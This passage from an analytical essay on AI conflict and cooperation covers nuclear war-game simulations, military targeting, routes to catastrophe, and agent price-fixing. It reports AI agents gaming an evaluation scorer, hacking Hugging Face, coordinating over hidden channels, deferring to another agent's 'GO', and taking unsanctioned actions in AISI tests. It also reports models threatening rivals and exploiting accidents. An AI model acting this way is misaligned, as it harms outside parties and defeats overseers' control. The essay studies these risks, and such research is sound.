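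The games therefore provide little evidence about whether models would find a peaceful settlement when one would benefit both sides, but more about what the models valued. Payne notes that the simulation did not spell out a leader's ultimate aim, so the models were free to give weight to human lives. GPT-5.2 seems to have done so to some extent, since it tried to avoid population centres even in its most extreme moves. Gemini, by contrast, threatened to attack them.

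The wording of the scenarios also pushed the models towards escalation. A model playing a leader whose alliances were at stake read that backing down would make allies defect, and one playing a declining power read that backing down would invite challenges around the world. In the games about rising and declining powers, models wrote that they had to act before their opportunity passed, which Payne counts as strong support for theories of preventive war. But Claude remarked in one of these games that, according to the scenario, the opportunity might not come again. Its reasoning may therefore have repeated the instructions rather than discovered the logic of a commitment problem.

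Payne answers the charge that he primed the models to fight by arguing that a recognisable historical setting lets them draw on relevant knowledge, and that each model kept its style whichever country it led. His best argument is that the same scenarios produced very different play. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond talk of nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini went as far as strategic nuclear threats there. This shows that the prompts did not dictate everything the models did. But the prompts and rules could still explain what all three models had in common, such as the refusal to concede, because all three were given the same ones.

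The models' threats mostly failed to make opponents back down. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated in the next turn only 25 per cent of the time. Accidents made matters worse, as private information usually does, because only one side knew that the escalation was unintended. That side could have told its opponent, but several models planned to exploit the mistake instead. Gemini, for example, wrote that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains.

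### Do simulations predict conduct?

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. He ran his own simulations, including one of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. He gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and had it explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Over hundreds of runs, nuclear use tended to occur when a side was about to lose a conventional campaign, and it usually stayed limited. Most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage.

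Keay's results are less alarming than Payne's but do not refute them. A model that has to consider restraint at every step will probably show more of it, just as a model will probably escalate more if it is told that hesitation means annihilation. Together, the two sets of simulations suggest that how a crisis is framed strongly affects what a model recommends. This is itself a problem for an army that uses a model as an adviser, because an officer who describes a situation as a last chance may get more aggressive advice than one who describes the same facts calmly.

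Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether the models were more warlike than human leaders would have been under the same rules. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. That study used older models, however, and Payne says such studies typically ask for a single decision rather than a long series. Keay compared his simulations with exercises involving people and reports that both pointed to the same threshold for using nuclear weapons.

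The lack of real stakes could bias results in either direction. A model may treat a simulated nuclear crisis as a story in which the weapons are expected to be used, yet advise real leaders more cautiously. A model that recognises a test may instead behave better than it would in real work. The first concern applies less to the migration experiment, because its agents did practical work on real machines instead of playing leaders. Agents also don't always confine their actions to the test, as Anderson shows with the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

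Newer models could make all these results obsolete, and Payne expected his three models to be superseded soon. Their successors may not be more peaceful. The newest models made peace more often in the migration experiment, but in the vending simulations Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and the later Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8.

Payne is concerned that armed forces already use language models to support decisions, and that a model's advice can shape a debate even if people make the final choice. He does not claim that a model is about to launch a missile. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios. GPT-5.2's results in his games are the most relevant to his concern, because an evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it the most restrained of the three models.

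## How conflict between machines could become a catastrophe

In these experiments, the participants lost only some files, some simulated money and a few fictional cities. For a conflict to become a catastrophe, the machines would need far more destructive power, and people would have to be unable to stop them in time. Armed forces already use AI in ways that are relevant to both conditions.

### AI in military decisions by late 2026

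The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and command software. A thousand targets a day is an extraordinary pace, one every 86 seconds. People could still spend longer than that checking each target, since many can work in parallel and planners can draw up lists before a war.

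A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI did the initial screening of data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. Unnamed people familiar with the operations told her that Maven also used Anthropic's Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that AI had cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*

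Critics doubt that those people can properly check what they approve. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target and that mistakes will follow. Critics gave a similar warning at a hearing in Washington in September, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

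On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor, or at least 168 people, according to Arab News. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But the Pentagon has not released its findings, and according to Arab News, the United States has not disclosed whether AI was involved. People have made mistakes of this kind without AI, as in 1988, when the overwhelmed crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 passengers.

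Maven recommends targets to people, whereas an autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets by itself. Campaigners in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) point to growing reports that armies are already testing and deploying such weapons. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that a person always choose the target. In November, governments agreed on two years of work towards international rules, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

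Governments have been more careful with nuclear weapons. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that AI for nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon, although some work continues, for instance on protecting command networks from hackers. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. But nuclear automation is much older than today's AI. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former American officials recall the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for retaliating even after an attack had killed the country's leaders.

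None of these accounts describes opposing AI systems provoking each other or bargaining. The claim that such systems could cause a catastrophe is a forecast based more on argument than on observation.

### Five premises

For a conflict between machines to become a catastrophe, five things have to be true:

1. Several AI systems of comparable power exist at the same time.
2. Their aims conflict.
3. Bargaining between them fails.
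4. They command highly destructive means.
5. The harm reaches people and cannot be undone.

Rival companies' models are already close in ability on some tasks. In the vending contest described earlier, for example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents finished about $400 apart. But the argument holds only if rival systems stay roughly equal until they can do enormous damage, and one developer might pull far ahead before then.

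Hammond and colleagues observe that the goals of real-world parties are rarely identical or completely opposed, so AI agents that serve them faithfully will both cooperate and compete, as people do. Most conflicts of aims lead to a lawsuit at worst. A catastrophe would require a dispute over something the parties would risk a great deal for, such as survival or lasting military superiority. Great wealth from AI might end many disputes over resources, but it could not give both of two rivals military superiority.

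The premise that bargaining will fail is probably the most doubtful. Theory shows that capable and loyal agents can fail to agree, and experiments have produced such failures. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, arms races developed even when the eight simulated nations started from neutral conditions. But copies of Mythos 5 ended 98 per cent of their disputes in a truce. Hammond and colleagues point out that a sufficiently robust AI could handle a crisis better than a person, because it can take in more information, consider more outcomes and judge its own uncertainty more accurately. It might also mediate disputes and monitor agreements. They add that AI systems may create harder problems than those they solve, just as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. This is a fair warning, but we can't infer from the analogy how often the harder problems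 would end in disaster.

The argument that the means for such destruction could exist comes largely from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and that this progress would include new weapons. Their examples include nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's and engineered diseases that could be worse than the Black Death, which killed between a third and half of Europe's population. They also describe a deadly drone the size of a large beetle. At about 16 cubic centimetres each, ten billion of these drones, more than one for every person on Earth, would fit in a large aircraft hangar, filling 160,000 of its roughly 250,000 cubic metres.

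A government can own such weapons without putting a machine in charge of them, and it has strong reasons to keep control of the deadliest. But the understanding between China and the United States covers only nuclear weapons, and an official who formally makes the final decision may approve whatever the system recommends. New technology can also improve defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, systems that detect new diseases early and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air.

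Even a highly destructive conflict might spare people if machines fought only machines. In *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, Critch and Russell (2023) agree that wars fought only between drones would be a major improvement on present warfare. But the technology would not be far from drones that could kill people on a massive scale. Even a war that killed a large part of humanity could leave survivors able to rebuild. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a full-scale nuclear war with today's arsenals would be unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, though the danger would be much greater with far larger arsenals.

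All five premises have to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe would be 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 3 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Someone can therefore find each premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. But rivals that coexist for decades will have many disputes, and even a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year means a chance of about 39 per cent over fifty years.

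Published estimates offer limited help in judging the risk of war between AI systems that obey their owners. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that people's inability to control AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. These are personal judgements, and they concern loss of control rather than war between obedient systems.

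### Escalation faster than people can intervene

The first route to catastrophe is the closest to current military practice:

1. Two hostile states let AI detect attacks and launch a response, because the slower side could lose its forces before it acts.
2. One side's system mistakes something harmless for an attack and responds.
3. The other side's system detects this response, which is real, and retaliates.
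4. By the time people understand what has happened, both sides have good evidence that they are at war.

Something similar happened on the stock market in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off American share prices in minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, as Critch and Russell point out, but nobody could do that after a missile strike.

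In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for the launch of five American missiles. According to Arab News, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles and refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists errors of this kind as a separate cause of conflict, in which one side punishes the other for something it did not do.

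An officer like Petrov can help only if he has time to think. Suppose a warning system raises two false alarms a year. If the duty officer catches 99 out of 100, one gets through every fifty years. If the officer has seconds instead of minutes and catches only 80 out of 100, one gets through every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point by imagining the Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times its speed, so that it lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

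Catastrophe could happen this way without misaligned AI, because each system may be defending its own side exactly as instructed. The main doubt is whether governments would let machines retaliate at all. They could automate only the interception of incoming missiles and drones, where speed matters most, and leave retaliation to people. A capable AI might also reason as Petrov did, using the general understanding of strategy that the warning system lacked. The danger is greatest if armies deploy systems that are fast but do not yet have that understanding.

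### An attack to stop a rival from pulling ahead

A state may attack a rival because it expects the rival's AI to leave it far behind. Suppose AI speeds up the rival's research, then its industry and finally its weapons production. The rival promises not to use its new strength, but it cannot bind its future leaders to that promise. The state falling behind therefore attacks the rival's data centres or chip factories while it still can, the rival retaliates, and the war spreads.

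MacAskill and Moorhouse call this danger by its usual name, "Thucydides' trap". They think it could arise if either China or the United States clearly began to overtake the other in power.

Nuclear weapons ought to discourage such an attack, because war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that even a large shift in power need not lead to it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. New technology could, however, weaken this deterrent. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a nuclear power with truly effective missile defences could strike first without fear of retaliation. A leading power that expected others to develop the same defences might strike before it lost its advantage.

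This route does not require misaligned AI, or even an AI that makes decisions, because people could make every decision. One could reasonably call the result a war about machines rather than a war between them. The declining state would also have to know it was falling behind. Outsiders can't easily see progress inside a secret laboratory, so secrecy might prevent an attack, or a false rumour might provoke one.

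### People as bystanders

Critch and Russell tell a fictional story in which people lose control without any machine rebelling. Companies adopt software that manages their business well. Fully automated companies are faster and cheaper, so the others copy them or fail. The automated companies prefer to trade with each other because dealing with people takes longer. Eventually, companies in materials, construction, power, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need. They continue to pursue profit and market share, and in the process use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then people depend on them for basic needs and struggle to agree on when and how to shut them down.

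Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents can exhaust a resource they share. Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage simulated fisheries, pastures and industrial pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced of these models prevented collapse only 54 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

This route requires misaligned AI at some point, though not necessarily at the start. Each system begins by doing what its company wants, but later even worried board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. In a more violent version, which requires misaligned AI from the start, systems that have escaped human control fight over territory or computing power, and people die because they are in the way.

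The story is least convincing in its long middle period, when people could still act. Companies have owners, who gain nothing from a business that no longer serves anyone, and governments can regulate or seize it. Critch and Russell compare the automated companies to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate or shut down. The comparison makes it believable that regulation would come late, but the oil industry, unlike the automated companies, has always needed human customers.

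### Threats against people

An opponent can pressure an agent by threatening the people the agent cares about. Suppose one system wants territory from another that protects a city. It threatens the city because the defender values the people there above all else. The defender refuses, either on principle or because it suspects a bluff. The threatener then carries out the threat so that others will believe its future threats.

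Let q be the probability that the target gives in, G what the threatener gains if it does, and c what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. A threatener that will carry out its threat whenever the target refuses can expect to gain if

q > c / (G + c)

If G is 4 and c is 1, the threat is worth making when the target gives in more than one time in five. The harm to the victims is not in the formula, and it affects the threatener's decision only because a target facing worse harm is more likely to give in. If AI makes attacks cheaper and c falls to 0.1, the threat is worth making even if the target gives in only about one time in forty. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI's growing skill at hacking could make extortion cheaper and more common if defences do not keep up.

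If a target never gives in to threats, an adversary that knows this and only wants to gain something has no reason to threaten it. But the target is still at risk from an adversary that has already committed itself to carrying out its threats.

A government or criminal gang could order an obedient AI to make threats, so an AI that makes threats doesn't have to be misaligned. Nuclear deterrence has long relied on putting whole populations at risk. A threat to harm people works on the defending AI because that AI shares its principal's concern for them. The Center on Long-Term Risk is especially worried about agents that deliberately cause suffering on an astronomical scale. It believes such cases are among the largest risks of extreme suffering from AI, but acknowledges that some very smart people disagree with its view of how likely catastrophic conflict is.

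### Could aligned systems solve the problem themselves?

Stefan Torges, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk article on preventing AI conflict, argues that aligning each system would not remove the danger and that it would be unsafe to leave the solution to the systems:

1. Each aligned system serves its own side. Alignment is enough only if the systems have identical goals and both know it.
2. Skill at bargaining does not settle which of several acceptable deals to choose, or what to assume about a rival that hides its strength.
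3. The systems could look for a rule to settle these questions, but each rule favours one side. They would have to bargain over the rule, then over how to choose the rule, and so on.
4. Training may already have fixed their ideas of an acceptable deal before they face the problem.

A system that accepted every offer would avoid conflict, but others would exploit it, so developers would be unlikely to build one.

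Torges compares upbringing to training, and cites experiments with people to show how upbringing can shape ideas of a fair deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers by students at Western universities usually ranged from 42 to 48 per cent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture. Torges treats this finding as weak evidence, because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

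He concludes that today's developers could agree more easily than their more far-sighted successors, because they do not yet know which rule would favour them and, being human, may care more about avoiding disaster than about getting a slightly better deal.

One reply is that the parties could fight a limited war, learn from it and negotiate again. Torges answers that highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could rule out a second chance. Another reply is that the endless bargaining over rules is less of an obstacle than it seems. People also argue about how to settle arguments, and they often accept the first reasonable procedure, such as tossing a coin. Torges claims only that nobody can count on AI systems to do the same. His argument is therefore a good reason to work on the problem early, but not evidence that bargaining will usually fail. His case for relying on developers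 also weakens once one of them is clearly ahead, because that company will know better which rules suit it.

### Dominance and merger

If one system became much stronger than all the others, no rival could fight it on anything like equal terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose that a country's capability is 1/t when it is t years away from the point at which its growth curve shoots upward. If a rival follows the same curve half a year later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

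1 + 0.5/t

This ratio is 1.1 when t is five years, 2 when t is half a year and 7 when t is one month. With exponential growth, it would be constant.

No growth continues without limit, so the rival could catch up once the leader's growth slowed. The prospect of dominance also makes a preventive attack tempting, so the period before one side wins could be especially dangerous. A dominant system would create a different danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon them, whereas a ruler with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would not need such supporters.

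Rivals might instead merge or agree to share the gains. Both sides could end up far better off than in a war, but they would need to agree on how to divide the gains, however large. Torges favours a single joint system if developers can agree on one, because there would then be no separate systems to bargain with each other. The developers would still have to agree on whose goals the system should serve, and any developer that stayed out could build a rival.

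Torges also expects developers to find it easier to make separate systems compatible than to run a joint project. He knows of no case in which organisations merged or built one system instead of several to solve a coordination problem. Countries joined projects such as the particle physics laboratory CERN, the Concorde airliner and the International Space Station mainly to share costs or expertise. He is more hopeful about a small number of private developers that understand the stakes than about competing national projects.

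### Human conflict and the balance of power

Another objection is that conflict among people who use AI matters more than conflict among machines. The evidence so far supports this. People decided to attack Iran, and Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. But the two concerns overlap, because human rivalries can lead to war through automated escalation, preventive attacks and threats. The objection is strongest as a claim about priorities, since ordinary diplomacy may prevent more harm than research into how machines bargain.

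Rivalry between AI systems could also protect people. If several systems have similar power, none of them can easily seize control, and people can turn to one for help against another. To prevent extreme concentration of power, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties.

This is a serious argument against trying to prevent war by letting one system dominate, but a balance of power has its own risks. A rival strong enough to stop a takeover is also strong enough to fight a ruinous war. Two systems that are indifferent to people could restrain each other without protecting anyone. The balance also depends on the systems remaining rivals, and they might do better by working together against the people they are supposed to protect.

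## When machines cooperate at other people's expense

The abilities that would keep AI systems from fighting, such as reading each other's intentions and keeping promises, would also help them work together against people. Making machines better at cooperating could therefore create a greater danger than it removes. The strength of this objection depends on who benefits when machines cooperate.

### Members and outsiders

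A deal can be a Pareto improvement for those who make it and still harm others. Suppose several sellers buy a product for 10 a unit and compete until the price is 11. At that price, customers buy 90 units. The sellers then agree to charge 15, and sales fall to 50. Their combined profit rises by 160, from 90 to 250. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, customers lose about 280 in total. Those who still buy pay 200 more, and those who stop buying lose about 80 worth of benefit.

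Now suppose that one agent writes software and another reviews it. The reviewer finds a serious mistake, but the two agree to keep quiet because both will get credit for finishing on time. Again both agents gain, but this time their own principal loses. Aligning each agent with its principal would prevent this cover-up, but it would not protect customers from a cartel, because the agents in a cartel may be serving their principals perfectly.

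Cooperation that leaves an outsider worse off isn't always wrong. Two bakers who open a shop together may take customers from a third, and few people would call that collusion. It is more workable to ask whether the outsiders lose more than the members gain, and whether the members broke a rule or duty that outsiders rely on. The cartel fails both tests. The cover-up clearly fails the second, and also fails the first if the mistake is serious.

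By the same test, breaking a promise can help outsiders. When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the price it had just agreed on with the other vending machines, it cheated its rivals but saved customers a cent a bottle.

### Price-fixing with and without messages

Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. If sellers with equal costs play only once, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to cost. Anthropic's agents all paid the same wholesale price and played repeatedly, each aiming to maximise its own profit.

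The agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

Selfish sellers can keep such an agreement because they compete repeatedly. Suppose eight sellers share a profit of 80 per round, so each earns 10. A seller that undercuts the rest by a penny takes nearly all of the 80, but only for one round if the others then cut their prices for good. Keeping to the agreed price is therefore more profitable if the seller expects the game to last more than eight rounds. With three sellers, the threshold is three rounds. The sellers don't need to send each other messages as long as they can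 all see the prices.

The result without messages is harder to interpret, because sellers in a competitive market also charge the same price. A cartel differs by keeping that price well above cost. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but does not report the final prices, the number of runs or which models were used. If Anthropic is right, a regulator could miss price-fixing even after reading every message between pricing agents.

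### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case of unwanted cooperation occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, without the full safeguards of its public products. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. Many of the tasks were impossible by accident.

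OpenAI later let METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, study the records together with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on a shared internal service on 8 July, and other agents found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

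OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the attackers ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. In the following days, agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

#### What the agents wanted

Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of them therefore looked for ways to make cheating appear legitimate. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

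Other accounts describe the motive differently. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. In August, OpenAI still named looking up solutions as a primary motive, but added that worry about the scorer often kept agents going long after they had the right code. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists both motives in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but says that learning about the scorer was more common. The accounts agree that the agents wanted to pass a test, and none suggests that they aimed to harm Hugging Face.

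#### What communication added

The agents divided the work, shared tools and warned one another about failed experiments. One became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so a lone agent could not run experiments that depended on seeing how an answer was scored. With the message board, one agent could submit an answer and the others could learn from the result. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little of their budget left and persuade them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances, and several agreed. By contrast, the o3 agents described earlier withheld information that they could have shared without losing anything.

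METR never saw the group find a general way to fool the scorer, and finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Their clumsiness is one of the better arguments for the objection, since a group that cooperated more skilfully might have done more damage.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for some hours, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined in. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the figure is weak evidence of how an average agent would respond. Some agents that found the board declined to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and reports that a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

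#### What remains disputed

Much of the evidence about motives comes from the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, objects that such reasoning can be a plausible story unrelated to how a model reached its decision, and that models may borrow phrases from science fiction. His objection is reasonable for the more dramatic quotations. But the messages and the attack are on record whatever caused them, and METR also based its view of the motive on what the agents did. For example, most of the coordinator's assignments concerned ways to make cheating look legitimate.

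Newport initially described the group as an ordinary program that splits its work among helpers. On 1 September he corrected this, noting that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents. He added that the main model had reportedly been tuned to cooperate. If so, the contact between agents would be less surprising but no less worrying, since developers have strong commercial reasons to train models this way.

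METR's investigation also had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and kept to seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the main model. With more than a thousand very long records to read, they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

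The incident is also weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

### Agents that left help for their successors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case in the same month. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

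In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. An agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it had left behind.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and errors in some instructions led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. AISI is also unsure whether the agents always understood they were dealing with real people. This case is much weaker evidence about cooperation than the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the actions were part of one agent's campaign. But it shows that agents from a second developer will also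 contact one another without being asked.

The two incidents make the objection hard to dismiss, because unwanted cooperation has already harmed an outside company, while the best-documented fights between agents took place in experiments. This evidence is not enough to show which danger will be greater in the future, when agents may control far more than a test account.

### Do groups of agents become more ambitious?

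The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a modest goal. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that groups of agents that escape control will tend to have more ambitious goals than their individual members, and he describes three mechanisms that could cause this.

The first is how groups form. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources than it has, so it is more likely to seek help. Suppose one agent in a hundred has such a goal and is 20 times as likely as the others to start a group. Ambitious agents would then start about 17 per cent of groups. This is far more than their share of the population, although most groups would still begin with modest aims. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

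Goals may also drift after a group has formed. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, the agents with more ambitious goals have more reason to win others over, so those goals may spread. Anderson considers this more speculative.

Finally, shutdowns may select for persistence. If people or accidents keep breaking up groups, the survivors will tend to be those that hide well and start again. Anderson expects these groups to be more ambitious too.

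He himself describes the evidence from the Hugging Face attack as mixed. Agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, as the first mechanism predicts. But they got stuck because their tasks were very hard or impossible, which has little to do with ambition. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any of its models. The evidence also counts against drift, because the group stayed focused on passing its test. As for selection, agents did set up a new message board after OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an earlier one. This shows that they were persistent, but not that they were ambitious, since agents can be extremely persistent about small goals.

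Anderson expects all three mechanisms to grow stronger as agents become more capable. They may, because capable agents would get stuck only on more ambitious projects. For now, the incident is better evidence that a group can do serious harm in pursuit of a modest goal.

### Deference and resistance

OpenAI believes that the secret communication came from training agents to work together. In one case, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it had permission. Agents that defer this easily make good subordinates, but they will also collude when the rest of the group does.

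Training agents to resist others has its own dangers. Claude models that had trained against hostile agents threatened their business rivals. Anderson warns that agents trained to stay focused on their own task may take extreme action to complete it, as Anthropic's agents did when they had incompatible orders.

The same model can be prone to both collusion and conflict, so the trade-off between them is not a simple scale. The Claude models that threatened their rivals also formed cartels with them, so a selfish agent may collude when that benefits it and cheat when cheating benefits it more. Copies of Mythos 5 nearly always made peace with one another, yet the model committed most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. The two set-ups differ too much to compare directly, but getting along with other agents evidently does not guarantee respect for outsiders.

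An agent's general level of trust is different from its ability to tell legitimate requests from harmful ones. Suppose an agent agrees to 90 per cent of legitimate requests from other agents and 60 per cent of harmful ones. Training that only makes it warier might lower these figures to 50 and 20 per cent, which would reduce collusion but also useful teamwork. Training that improves its judgement might leave the first figure at 90 per cent and lower the second to 10. In this example, the trade-off between preventing collusion and preserving teamwork comes from the agent's poor judgement.

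Mythos 5's results in Anthropic's tests of whom to believe suggest that judgement can improve, but those tests were about whether a claim was true. An agent may believe only true claims and still join a cartel or an attack without asking whether it has permission.

### What would count as evidence

To show that one disposition can avoid both collusion and conflict, researchers would have to put the same model, with the same training, through at least four situations:

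- Agents receive incompatible orders. They should stop without sabotage and tell their users about the clash.
- Competing sellers have a private channel, and later only public prices. Prices should stay close to the competitive level in both cases.
- Agents face an impossible task, and other agents invite them to cheat. They should decline and report the invitation to a person.
- Agents share a legitimate task. They should help one another as much as before.

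The last situation matters because a model could pass the third by refusing to work with anyone. Researchers would also need to compare the model with a version without the training, and to include agents from other developers.

In the third situation, testers should plant the harmful invitation themselves. If one agent in 10,000 would start a secret message board, a test with 100 agents would find nothing 99 per cent of the time, while a company running 50,000 agents could expect five boards. Once a board exists, the danger depends on how many of the agents that find it join in.

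Anthropic's experiments come closest to such a test, but Anthropic does not name the models in its pricing game, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models that made peace with their rivals also fixed prices with them.

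## Training, rules and agreements that could secure cooperation

Tests can reveal that agents fight or collude, but other measures are needed to prevent this or limit the harm. Developers can change how they train agents. Operators of markets, platforms and public services can set rules for the agents that interact there. Rival companies and governments can make agreements about the systems they build.

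### Rewarding an agent for its effect on others

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the actions that earned the most reward more likely. The reward normally depends only on the model's own result. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that this makes models greedy. They trained open models from several developers in three two-player games, and all of them ended up at or near the payoff for purely selfish play. Similarly, outside the laboratory, programs that gather training data for language models have taken down small code-hosting sites by sending too many requests at once.

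In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on a private draw of rock, paper or scissors. The players each send one message, then claim a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, each player gets coins in proportion to its claim. Their combined payoff is highest if the player who values the coins more takes them all, which gives each an average of 50 per round. If both always claim all ten, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 per round.

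One remedy is to reward each agent for the total both players earn. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 with one another but only 17.5 against a greedy agent, which got 50.6. Few companies would use an agent that can be exploited this way to negotiate for them.

Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, in which an agent's concern for the other player depends on how the game has gone so far. The advantage of an action is how much better things went after it than they did on average in comparable games. Training works as follows:

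1. The model plays many complete games against itself and against earlier versions of itself. The earlier versions keep it from learning to deal only with its current habits.
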